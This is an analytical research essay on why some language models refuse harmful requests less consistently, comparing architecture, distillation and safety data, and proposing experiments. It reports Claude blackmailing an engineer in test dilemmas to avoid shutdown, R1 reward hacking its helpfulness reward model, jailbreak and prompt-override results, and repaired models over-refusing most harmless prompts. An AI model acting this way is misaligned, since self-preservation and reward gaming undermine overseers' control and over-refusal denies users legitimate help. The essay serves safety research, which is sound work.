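gpt-oss-120b is a very sparse mixture-of-experts model. It has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, or 4.4%, compared with 5.5% for R1. It wasn't especially expensive either. OpenAI puts its training run at 2.1 million GPU hours, somewhat less than DeepSeek reports for V3, and gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer. OpenAI also stores the expert weights at about four bits per parameter to save memory.

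OpenAI tested both models on difficult conversations modelled on real use, and separately on known jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of answers that OpenAI's graders did not consider unsafe. The ranges are calculated from the results for 11 categories of harm.

| Model | Worst category | Best category | Range | Worst category under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.2 | 96.7 | 27.5 | 97.9 |
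| gpt-oss-20b | 65.6 | 95.1 | 29.5 | 96.0 |
| o4-mini | 65.8 | 93.2 | 27.4 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 93.9 | 36.6 | – |

gpt-oss-120b is as even across categories as o4-mini and more even than GPT-4o. All four models do worst on non-violent illegal acts, so this weak spot probably comes from the prompts or from OpenAI's policies. Other groups' tests, such as *FlagEval Findings Report*, also found that gpt-oss refuses well.

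So a mixture-of-experts design does not necessarily make a model's refusals weak. Routing may still make refusals somewhat less consistent, even if good training outweighs the effect, and a dense model with the same safety training might be more consistent. o4-mini can't serve as the dense model in that comparison because OpenAI has not disclosed its architecture.

These results do not single out safety data as the reason for gpt-oss's success either, because OpenAI also filtered harmful material, especially about biological weapons, from the pretraining text and used reinforcement learning techniques like those behind o3.

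gpt-oss did have one clear weakness. In tests where a user tries to override an instruction in the system prompt to withhold a phrase, gpt-oss-120b held firm 78.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models on conflicts of this kind and does not know why they did worse.

### Base, distilled and safety-trained models

The most direct comparison of models with and without added safety data comes from *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, a March 2025 paper by researchers at China Unicom. They tested R1's six distilled models, six "base" models, and versions of the distilled models that they had given extra safety training.

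The results come from a Chinese benchmark with two tasks. One consists of multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content. The other measures how often a model refuses risky questions, how often it responds responsibly, and how often it says something harmful. Each row of the table is an average over six models.

| Models | Correct on recognizing risk | Refusals | Responsible answers | Harmful answers |
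|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.17% | 60.65% | 55.58% | 5.58% |
| Distilled | 74.00% | 59.36% | 50.65% | 3.13% |
| Distilled, then safety-trained | 83.12% | 66.92% | 65.88% | 1.55% |

The researchers conclude that distillation compromises safety. The distilled models recognized risk less accurately and gave fewer responsible answers, but they also gave fewer harmful answers and refused only slightly less often. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 463 questions, in which case the drop in refusals would be about six questions per model.

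A bigger problem is that the first two rows aren't a before-and-after comparison for five of the six distilled models. The "base" models are all Instruct versions, which Alibaba or Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Those five distilled models started without that training, so for them the study compares two kinds of post-training on related pretrained models. The table below gives percentages for each pair, with the Instruct version first.

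| Pair | Correct on recognizing risk | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

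Only the last row compares the same model before and after distillation. Distillation made that model worse at recognizing risk, but the model refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful answers. The researchers suggest that the Llama models gained from the Chinese text in DeepSeek's samples, which is not an inherent part of distillation.

The other rows show the pattern we would expect if data mattered most. The distilled version gave more harmful answers than its Instruct counterpart only where the counterpart had given none, and it gave far fewer where the counterpart was a weak model specialized in mathematics. All six distilled models learned from the same 800,000 samples, which may have made them more similar in safety. Some of this pattern could also be chance, since models with extreme scores tend to score less extremely in a second comparison.

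For the safety training, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights on about 50,000 examples, a mix of instructions on matters such as discrimination and rights infringement and reasoning samples meant to preserve the models' other abilities. The gains were largest on discrimination, one of the subjects the data targeted and the one where the distilled models had been weakest. The researchers also gave the full R1 the same training. Its accuracy at recognizing risk rose by 20.29 points, more than that of any of the dense distilled models, so expert routing clearly didn't stop it from learning.

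How far the new behaviour would carry is less clear. The same group built the benchmark and the training data, and the test included no jailbreaks and no measure of over-refusal. (The study's text also overstates one result. It says that refusals across all seven R1 models rose by 18.39%, but its own table shows a rise from 60.54% to 68.93%, or 8.39 points.)

### Repairing distilled models

Two other repairs, both from April 2025, included jailbreaks in their tests. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 examples in *STAR-1*. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. They then had R1 write a reasoning trace and an answer for each request, using a written policy for that kind of harm. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning. The researchers kept only those with full marks on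 all three, then cut them to a varied set of 1,000. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on this set took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

The table gives the percentages of safe answers to the plain requests in *StrongREJECT* and to a separate set of jailbreaks. The "gap" column is the first percentage minus the second.

| Model | Version | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Instruct | 92.3 | 60.4 | 31.9 |
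| Qwen 1.5B | Distilled from R1 | 18.2 | 53.2 | −35.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Distilled, then repaired | 93.3 | 84.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Instruct | 95.5 | 57.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen 7B | Distilled from R1 | 36.1 | 50.0 | −13.9 |
| Qwen 7B | Distilled, then repaired | 99.0 | 87.6 | 11.4 |
| Llama 8B | Instruct | 99.0 | 73.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 8B | Distilled from R1 | 59.1 | 53.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, then repaired | 100.0 | 92.8 | 7.2 |

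The Instruct models, which are dense and come from large companies, are the ones whose refusals generalize poorly here. They refuse nearly all plain requests but fail on a quarter to two-fifths of the jailbreaks. The distilled models are weak on both tests. Because the two tests contain different requests, the gap between a model's results on them doesn't measure only the effect of jailbreaking. The negative gaps probably mean that the jailbreak set contains milder requests or ones that small models have trouble following.

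Even so, the repair improved safety beyond familiar requests. The repaired models were 20 to 30 points safer than the Instruct models on jailbreaks, and their reasoning scores fell by an average of only 1.1%. The tests were also fairly independent of the training data. A later study that used the full set of 41,000 requests reports that none of them appear in either test.

The repair is also the best evidence that distillation itself is not the problem. In both cases, R1 generated the text and the students learned from it by supervised fine-tuning. The students refused poorly when the prompts were mostly mathematics and code, but improved to refusing well when Wang and colleagues added 1,000 harmful requests with policies attached.

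#### The cost in harmless requests

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first tried giving R1 written policies, but it sometimes avoided a strict rule by arguing that the request belonged in a more lenient category. They then took a blunter approach, telling R1 to refuse clearly whenever it noticed an obvious risk and discarding any answer without an explicit refusal. This left 10,000 examples with plain harmful requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks.

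The next table shows the results before and after training. The first three columns of results give compliance scores from 0 to 1 (lower is safer) for the same *StrongREJECT* requests in different forms. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that the model fully refused.

| Distilled model | Plain | Persuasive rewording | Automated jailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
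|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 18.0 → 72.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.58 → 0.02 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 8.4 → 88.8 |
| Llama 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.63 → 0.01 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 6.8 → 35.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.07 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 4.8 → 23.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.10 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 4.8 → 18.8 |

The training eliminated harmful answers to plain requests and greatly reduced them under jailbreaks. But the largest model still scored 27%, so refusals didn't generalize completely even with 5,000 jailbreaks in the data.

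After training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 88.8% of the safe prompts in that test, up from 8.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the increase as slight. It also refused 98.0% of the unsafe prompts, up from 35.5%, so it had nearly stopped distinguishing between the two. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to distinguish them better, refusing 81.0% of the unsafe prompts and 18.8% of the safe ones. Every training example was a refusal of a harmful request, so the data included no examples of when *not* to refuse.

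### What better data leave behind

Good safety data may not fully replace what a model learned earlier. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had seven reasoning models (the teachers) write policy-based answers to the 41,000 requests from *STAR-1*, then trained six smaller dense models (the students) on those answers. Although the prompts were the same, some teachers produced much safer students than others, and neither the teacher's size nor its own safety predicted which. Students lost more general ability when their teachers were small. One 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its general performance after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

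The students often failed inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a student's single answer had been unsafe, most of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the student would have written before safety training, judging by its token probabilities and internal vectors.

The researchers tested this by picking, from each set of eight answers, the one whose internal vector least resembled the original model's. This cut the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while picking at random made almost no difference. They conclude that students keep unsafe behaviour from their base models.

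The similarity alone wouldn't prove that. Safety training mainly taught the students to write refusals, so refusals are bound to look less like the original model's output than other answers do. The researchers also trained only small adapters, which may leave more of the old behaviour in place than full fine-tuning would. But if the researchers are right, two models with identical safety data could still refuse differently because of their pretraining or earlier fine-tuning. That would weaken the strongest version of the data explanation, but it wouldn't support the case against cheap training, since an expensive base model's earlier training could affect refusals in the same way.

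### Why the kind of data matters

The best evidence that different data can make safe behaviour generalize differently comes from an Anthropic study of models' own actions rather than their refusals. Earlier tests placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data to see which data would stop such behaviour.

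| Added training data | Size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasoning, more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About the same as with 85 million |

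The researchers got the ethical reasoning by adding instructions to the system prompt while Claude wrote the answers, then removing those instructions before training. Deliberative alignment uses the same method. Training on answers that only showed good behaviour helped a little, and training on answers that also gave the reasons helped much more.

However, training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The advice data did better on those audits, even though they looked much less like the test and contained no situations where the AI itself had to act. The quality of the advice also mattered, since the rate of misaligned actions went back up to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution.

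The original failure also looks like a gap in what the safety data covered. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chat-based training, without changing the users' requests, behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, although the tools weren't useful for those requests. A similar gap might help explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's tool-using tasks, though those tasks also looked less malicious.

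These experiments kept the pretrained model the same and varied the data, which comparisons between companies cannot do. They cover only one company's models, and the results may not hold for refusals. But they show that a developer with a large budget can leave a serious gap in its safety data, and that a small, well-chosen dataset can work better than a large one that resembles the test.

### When data are how cost acts

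Whether the data explanation is an alternative to the claim that cost-saving training weakens refusals, as is often assumed, depends on why the developer chose the data. Suppose a model refuses less often when the wording is unfamiliar, and the gap in refusal rates, in percentage points, depends on two choices as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Narrow safety data | Broad safety data |
|---|---|---|
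| Cheap training method | 40 | 15 |
| Expensive training method | 35 | 10 |

Developer A has little money, so it uses the cheap method and buys narrow data. With more money, it would have used the expensive method and broad data. Its small budget therefore widened the gap from 10 points to 40. The narrow data account for 25 of those 30 points and the cheap method for 5. Both the budget and the data explain the weaker refusals, because the small budget had most of its effect by leading A to buy narrow data.

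Developer B also uses the cheap method and narrow data, but it cares little about refusals and would have bought the same data on any budget. A larger budget would have narrowed its gap only from 40 points to 35. The data are therefore a separate cause, and the budget does not explain all 30 points.

The two developers' models behave identically, so testing the models can't distinguish A from B. Distinguishing them requires knowing what each developer would have done with more money. The remedy is the same for both, since broad data would remove 25 points in each case.

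The table is also based on the assumption that the two effects are additive. If routed experts learn less from each safety example, a mixture-of-experts model might need more data than a dense one to reach the same result. Broad data might then narrow the gap by only 15 points with the cost-saving method, and it would make no sense to attribute separate shares of the gap to data and architecture.

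DeepSeek's distilled models look more like developer B's. A safety stage would have taken very little compute, as the 45-minute repair shows, and DeepSeek already had labelled safety prompts from its work on R1. Presumably it had other priorities, or wasn't trying to demonstrate safety with these models.

R1 itself is harder to classify. DeepSeek used its preference rewards so briefly for a technical reason, the reward hacking it documented with the helpfulness reward model. But more money might have bought reward models that were harder to exploit. Claude 4 is the clearest case of narrow data without a tight budget.

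### Size, policies and filters

**Model size** could also produce differences that look like effects of cost-saving training, because small models are cheaper. In *RealSafe-R1*, before the repair, persuasive rewording changed the compliance score by −0.03 in the smallest distilled model and by +0.36 in the largest, and the change rose steadily with size in between. All five models are dense and learned from the same samples, so neither routing nor a difference in distillation data explains this.

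Larger models may just be better at following a complicated prompt and giving a usable answer, which raises their scores. The models also come from different base models, which matters too. The repaired 7-billion-parameter Qwen refused 88.8% of harmless prompts, while the similarly sized 8-billion-parameter Llama refused only 35.6%. Size can't explain why R1's jailbreak rise was three times V3's, since the two have the same number of parameters.

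Refusing more often also does not necessarily make a model safer. On harmful prompts from real conversations, the share that the distilled models fully refused fell from 78.2% in the smallest model to 49.6% in the largest. But when Wang and colleagues tested four of these models on prompts from the same collection, the share of safe answers rose with size, from 52.7% at 1.5 billion parameters to 77.6% at 14 billion. The larger models seem to have answered more often, but more safely.

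**Refusal policies** differ between companies and countries. DeepSeek's rules for its external filter require answers to follow local policies and forbid teaching people to get around network restrictions. A tester elsewhere might count a refusal on that subject as over-refusal. OpenAI graded gpt-oss against its own policies, which favours models trained to follow them. Policies can explain why a model refuses one topic and not another, such as why R1 supplies song lyrics. They are a poor explanation for differences between wordings of the same request, because a developer who wants a model to refuse a plain request is unlikely to want it to comply when someone adds a jailbreak.

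Relying on outside filters could lead a developer to put less work into the model's own refusals. In DeepSeek's own tests, its filter stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, and DeepSeek recommends that others who run R1 add a similar one. OpenAI could not count on a filter for gpt-oss, since anyone can download the model and run it without one, so it had more reason to train refusals into the model. It is not known whether DeepSeek did less safety training because it had a filter. If it did, the filter would be another reason for limited safety data, unrelated to the low cost of training.

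## Experiments that could separate the causes

Models from different companies differ in safety data, policies and size, so the cleanest comparisons are between models from the same developer. Two of the suspected causes vary separately within Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 family.

According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba pretrained all eight models on the same 36 trillion tokens. It then post-trained the two flagships, one dense and one mixture-of-experts, in four stages: fine-tuning on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fine-tuning to add a non-reasoning mode, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 general tasks. Alibaba instead distilled the other six models from the flagships, first by fine-tuning them on text the flagships generated and then by on-policy distillation. Five of these six are dense and one is mixture-of-experts, so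 the family includes both architectures under both post-training methods.

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested all four models on 1,128 harmful prompts. Each cell gives the share of answers without an explicit refusal, then the answers' risk rating on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

| | Dense | Mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | Qwen3-14B: 59.5%, risk 5.8 | Qwen3-30B-A3B: 29.5%, risk 3.2 |
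| Full post-training | Qwen3-32B: 46.2%, risk 4.3 | Qwen3-235B-A22B: 79.6%, risk 20.7 |

The right-hand column looks better among the distilled models and much worse among the flagships. If expert routing weakened refusals, that column should look worse in both rows. Distillation doesn't appear to be the cause either, since the distilled models explicitly refused more often on average than the fully trained ones.

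The distilled row is the better comparison because Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had the same pretraining data and the same kind of distillation, and are about equally capable. Their base models scored 81.1 and 81.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Routing should also be especially likely to cause problems in Qwen3-30B-A3B, because each token uses eight of 128 experts, there is no shared expert, and Alibaba balanced the load in a way meant to make experts specialize. Yet Qwen3-30B-A3B got the lowest risk rating of the eight Qwen3 models.

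The 30-point difference in explicit refusals may partly reflect differences in phrasing, because Gao and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this method undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style. The risk ratings avoid that problem, and the two distilled models have similar ratings.

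Size confounds nearly everything else in the table. The mixture-of-experts flagship has seven times as many total parameters as the dense one, and the family has no dense model that large. Gao and colleagues attribute the flagship's poor result to an "always-help" tendency in very large models. They can't rule out architecture, though Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same number of experts per layer and doesn't have this problem. Both distilled models are also smaller than the flagship in their column. Even among the five distilled dense models, the share of answers without an explicit refusal fell from 99.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 54.0% at 4 billion, then rose to 70.2% at 8 billion. Since neighbouring models with the same kind of training can differ by 16 points, a comparison of any single pair is weak evidence.

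None of these scores measures evenness. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer by reporting rates of harmful responses in seven categories for the two dense models. The overall rates were almost identical, at 10.4% for the distilled 14B model and 10.7% for the 32B flagship. The range across categories was 10.1 points for the distilled model and 7.8 for the flagship, a difference that could easily be chance.

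Two newer pairs come closer in total size. The scores are from *aiXamine*, where a higher score is better in both columns.

| Model | Type | Resistance to jailbreaks | Answering harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 99.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mixture-of-experts | 98.7 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dense | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Mixture-of-experts | 72.7 | 82.3 |

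The dense model does slightly better in every comparison. The Qwen3.5 models score too close to the top of the jailbreak scale for a difference to show clearly. Google's Gemma 4 pair is more useful, and its models are less than a point apart on jailbreaks. Both mixture-of-experts models have a shared expert, according to Meng and colleagues, which should reduce any effect of routing. Any effect in models like these is probably small, and finding it will take an experiment designed to detect it.

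### Sixteen training recipes

The full experiment would vary four factors, each with two settings, and train a model with each of the 16 combinations.

| Factor | Expensive or thorough setting | Cheap or thin setting | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Dense | Mixture-of-experts | Pretraining text |
| Source of ordinary answers | Reference answers | A teacher model's answers | Prompts |
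| Length of post-training | Ten passes | One pass | Examples |
| Safety data | Broad | Narrow | Number of safety examples |

Every model would also train on refusals from the same source. Otherwise the distilled models would learn the teacher's refusals while the others learned from a different source, and the experiment would again confound the effects of distillation and safety data.

In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) built something like the narrow setting by fine-tuning the dense Qwen3.5-27B on 7,019 refusals covering suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. The model refused almost perfectly within those subjects, but the new behaviour generalized poorly outside them. A broad setting would spread about the same number of examples over many more subjects, languages and styles.

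The experimenters should keep at least one language and one style of wording out of both the broad and the narrow data. If only the broad data contain Swahili, for example, Swahili requests would test generalization to an unfamiliar form only in the models trained on the narrow data. The experimenters should write the test requests in a plain familiar form and in each withheld form. They also need harmless requests in the same forms, to catch models that close the gap by refusing anything unusual.

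### Three unfair ways to match the architectures

A dense model has one size and a mixture-of-experts model has two, so "otherwise equal" has no single meaning. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives these possible partners:

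| What is equal | Dense partner | Training text | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3 billion | 36 trillion tokens | Mixture-of-experts model has ten times the capacity |
| Total parameters | 30 billion | 36 trillion tokens | Dense model uses ten times the compute |
| Training compute | 14 billion, for example | 7.7 trillion tokens | Dense model reads about a fifth as much text |

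(The dense model with 3 billion parameters also matches on compute. The last row lets the dense model spend the same compute differently, on more parameters and less text, which developers often prefer.)

A fair test has to use all three comparison models, because each comparison favours a different side. If the mixture-of-experts model refuses less evenly than even the 3-billion-parameter dense model, its extra capacity can't be the reason, and there is a strong case that routing is. If it refuses less evenly than only the 30-billion-parameter model, size or compute is enough to explain the difference. Models could also be matched on ability, as Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest. This answers the practical question of which of two equally useful models refuses more evenly, but it can hide differences in how they became useful.

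### The interaction is the claim

A suitable statistical model predicts whether a given answer is harmful:

*log-odds of a harmful answer = b₀ + b₁A + b₂D + b₃T + b₄N + U × (c₀ + c₁A + c₂D + c₃T + c₄N) + request + run*

*A* is 1 for a mixture-of-experts model and 0 for a dense one. Likewise, *D* marks distillation, *T* a short post-training, *N* narrow safety data and *U* an unfamiliar form of input. The last two terms allow for requests that are harder to refuse and for training runs that turn out worse by chance.

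The *b* coefficients describe how each cost-saving method changes the harmful rate on familiar requests. A large *b₁* would mean that mixture-of-experts models refuse less in general, which is a separate fault from poor generalization. The *c* coefficients describe the gap between familiar and unfamiliar requests. *c₀* is how much an unfamiliar form raises the log-odds in the most thoroughly trained dense model, and *c₁* is how much more it raises them in a mixture-of-experts model. If cost-saving methods make refusals generalize less well, then *c₁*, *c₂* or *c₃* is above zero. *c₄* tests the rival explanation in the same way.

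One more term would be worth adding, *A × N × U*, to test whether narrow data do more damage in a mixture-of-experts model.

As with range and ratio, the choice of scale can change the result. Suppose unfamiliar wording raises one model's harmful rate from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 50%. Both rates rise by 10 percentage points, so on that scale there is no interaction. In log-odds, the first rises by 0.81 and the second by 0.41, so the safer model looks less even across wordings. Experimenters should choose the scale in advance.

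### How many prompts, and how many models

Start with the simple comparison of a 20% harmful rate with a 30% one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n = 7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 prompts*

where 7.85 is the constant for that combination of power and significance. This is enough to show that one model has a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

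Showing that two models have different gaps is harder, because the comparison includes sampling error from four rates instead of two. Detecting a 10-point difference between two such gaps takes about 580 prompts in each of the four groups, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 2,300. Many safety tests have a few hundred prompts, so they can show that one model has a gap but have little chance of showing that another model's gap is smaller.

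Judge errors increase the number of prompts needed. If a judge shrinks differences to 60% of their true size, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the requirement rises from 580 prompts to about 1,600. Testing both models on the same requests in both forms, as Latif and colleagues did with Qwen3's thinking mode on and off, reduces the number needed because the difficulty of each request partly cancels out. If a model's results on any two versions of a request have a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs half as many requests.

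Asking for several answers per request also helps, because refusals varied so much between attempts in the tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues. But the analysis has to treat 25 answers to one request as repeated measurements of that request, not as answers to 25 separate requests.

#### Repeating the training

No number of prompts can compensate for having trained only one model of each kind. Two training runs with the same recipe but different random seeds will produce slightly different gaps, and a test with a million prompts would measure that accident very precisely. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of *s* points, detecting a difference of *d* points takes roughly

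*runs per group = 2 × 7.85 × s² ÷ d²*

For *d* = 10 and *s* = 5, this gives about four runs per group, or five or six once we allow for estimating *s* from so few runs. If *s* is 10 instead, it gives 16. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of *s* for refusal gaps, so a pilot study should measure it first. The statistical model also needs a term that lets the gap vary from run to run, because otherwise the *c* coefficients will look far more certain than they are.

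Eight of the 16 recipes are dense and eight are mixture-of-experts, and each of the other factors also splits them evenly. Every run can therefore be used in the comparison for every factor. Three runs of each recipe would give 48 models, with 24 on each side of every comparison.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* uses a design worth copying. It repeats a fine-tuning experiment with five seeds, each with a new sample of the training data and a new adapter initialization. Within a seed, all the methods train on the same sample, so none gains an advantage from a favorable sample. The paper then measures refusals on 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts, using a judge from a different model family.

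Architecture is harder to test than the other factors because developers fix it before pretraining. Fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B with 24 seeds provides a lot of evidence about that model, but very little about mixture-of-experts models in general. The experiment therefore needs to repeat the comparison across several pairs of pretrained models, preferably from different developers.

### What each explanation predicts

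Three changes to the training data would pull the explanations apart. "Gap" here means the extra harmful answers on unfamiliar forms of a request.

| Explanation | All models get the same safety data | Teacher refusals join the transfer data | Safety data cover more topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert routing | Mixture-of-experts models keep a wider gap than dense ones | Gap narrows less in mixture-of-experts students | Gap narrows most in mixture-of-experts models, as refusals reach more experts |
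| Distillation itself | Distilled models keep a wider gap | Little change | Gap narrows equally, and distilled models stay behind |
| Short post-training | Briefly trained models keep a wider gap, which extra passes close | Little change without extra passes | Gap narrows less in briefly trained models |
| Safety data | Differences between cheap and expensive models disappear | Gap closes as far as the new refusals reach | Gap narrows about equally in every model |

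Equalizing the safety data is the strongest of these tests, because only the data explanation predicts that the differences will disappear. Broadening the topics is the weakest, because every explanation predicts some improvement. The result depends on whether one kind of model improves more than another, and detecting that requires the larger sample sizes. Models that already refuse nearly everything will also have little room to improve, which could be mistaken for a real difference between designs.

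The middle column has a complication, because adding a teacher's refusals changes both what the student learns about refusing and whose prose it learns to imitate. In tests on Qwen3-32B, *ThinkSafe* cut the average rate of harmful responses from 19.7% to 5.6% with refusals the model had generated itself, while the model's reasoning score stayed at about 83. Safety data written by another model lowered that score to 79.8. The experiment therefore needs three versions of the transfer data: one without refusals, one with the teacher's refusals, and one with the student's own refusals of the same requests. If both kinds of refusal close the gap equally, the gap came from the lack of refusals, and the teacher's style hardly matters.

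Over-refusal could look like success in any column. *ThinkSafe* reports that Qwen3-32B, after training on flat refusals, declined 39.2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The results will also be less clear-cut than these predictions. A gap might come half from narrow data and a quarter from routing, so the predictions in two rows would each be partly right. Estimating all the *c* coefficients together, from the same set of models, is meant to account for such mixed causes.

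### Testing the router directly

The factorial experiment could show that mixture-of-experts models refuse less evenly without showing that routing is the reason. A more direct test would measure whether a model refuses less often when a prompt uses experts that were rarely used during safety training.

To measure this, the experimenters first run the safety data through the trained model and record what share *sᵢ* of the gate weight each expert *i* receives in each layer. They then do the same for a test prompt, which gives shares *qᵢ*. The overlap in that layer is

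*overlap = Σ min(qᵢ, sᵢ)*

The overlap is 1 if a prompt uses the experts in the same proportions as the safety data, and 0 if it uses none of the same experts. Suppose a layer has four experts, and the safety data use them in shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A prompt with shares of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 has an overlap of 0.9, and one with shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 has an overlap of 0.4. Averaging over the layers gives one number per prompt. The calculation should use only the prompt's tokens, because including the response made the *SAFEX* results hard to interpret.

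Prompts that differ from the safety data in routing will usually differ in meaning too, and any model may refuse less on subjects it never practised. The best way to hold meaning fixed is to compare rewordings of one request. With 300 requests and 20 rewordings of each, the analysis becomes

*log-odds of refusal = request + β × overlap + γ × similarity of meaning*

The request term accounts for everything the 20 versions share. The similarity score, which comes from a separate language model, accounts for any change in meaning between the original and a rewording. If the routing explanation is right, β should be above zero.

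A positive β would not prove that routing is the cause. As with routing drift, the cause could be how the model represents the request internally, in which case a dense model might fail on the same wording. Giving the same 6,000 prompts to a dense model trained on the same safety data would test this. If the dense model also refuses less often on the rewordings that have low overlap in the mixture-of-experts model, then low overlap is largely a marker of odd wording. Only the part of β that the dense model doesn't share is evidence that routing is the cause.

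#### Changing the routing on purpose

An intervention would be more convincing than a correlation. Experimenters could train two copies of one base model on identical safety examples. One copy would route tokens normally, while the other would send some of the safety tokens to randomly chosen experts, so that refusal training reached experts the router would otherwise have skipped. If missed experts are the problem, the second copy should have a smaller gap on withheld wordings.

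The random routing could itself do harm, because some experts would receive input they can't handle. A third copy should therefore get the same amount of random routing, but only on harmless examples. Every copy uses its own router at test time, unlike in the experiment by Liang and colleagues.

Shared experts should also make overlap matter less. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash both have about 30 billion parameters, but the Qwen model has no shared experts, while the GLM model has one in each of its 46 mixture-of-experts layers, so β should be larger in the Qwen model. The two models come from different developers, so this result would be supporting evidence at most.

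### Models, data and a rough bill

The base versions of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are a good starting point because Alibaba matched their pretraining text. But both may still show effects of earlier safety training, because Alibaba used older Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of that text, including instructions and answers to questions, and some of those answers could be refusals. OLMo 2 and OLMoE are smaller and less closely matched, but researchers can search their public training text for refusals.

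The safety data could come from *STAR-1*, which gathered 41,000 deduplicated harmful requests, enough for a broad set and a narrow set of equal size. The tests could come from the suite in *Olmo 3*, which already combines HarmBench and StrongREJECT with XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts in jailbreak form. WildJailbreak is particularly useful because it shows whether a model is reacting to the harm or to the style. Not all of these sets offer the same request in several forms, so the experimenters would have to write many of the rewordings and have people check that they kept the original meaning.

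The judge should come from outside the model families under test, and a second judge would help with borderline answers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier with a strict mode, which counts controversial cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. If a difference between models appears in only one mode, it depends on how the judge classifies controversial cases. Alibaba made both this classifier and the Qwen models, so the classifier shouldn't be the only judge of those models.

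The computing is affordable if every recipe uses supervised fine-tuning. The estimates below assume that each GPU rents for $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed for V3, and sustains 400 trillion operations per second. They exclude the costs of staff, failed runs and evaluation.

| Experiment | Rough cost of computing |
|---|---|
| 48 fine-tuning runs on one Qwen3 pair, 50 million tokens per pass | $1,500 to $5,000 |
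| The same on four pairs of base models | Up to $20,000 |
| Pretraining one small mixture-of-experts model and its three dense partners on up to 1 trillion tokens | $90,000 |
| Pretraining three such sets | $275,000 |

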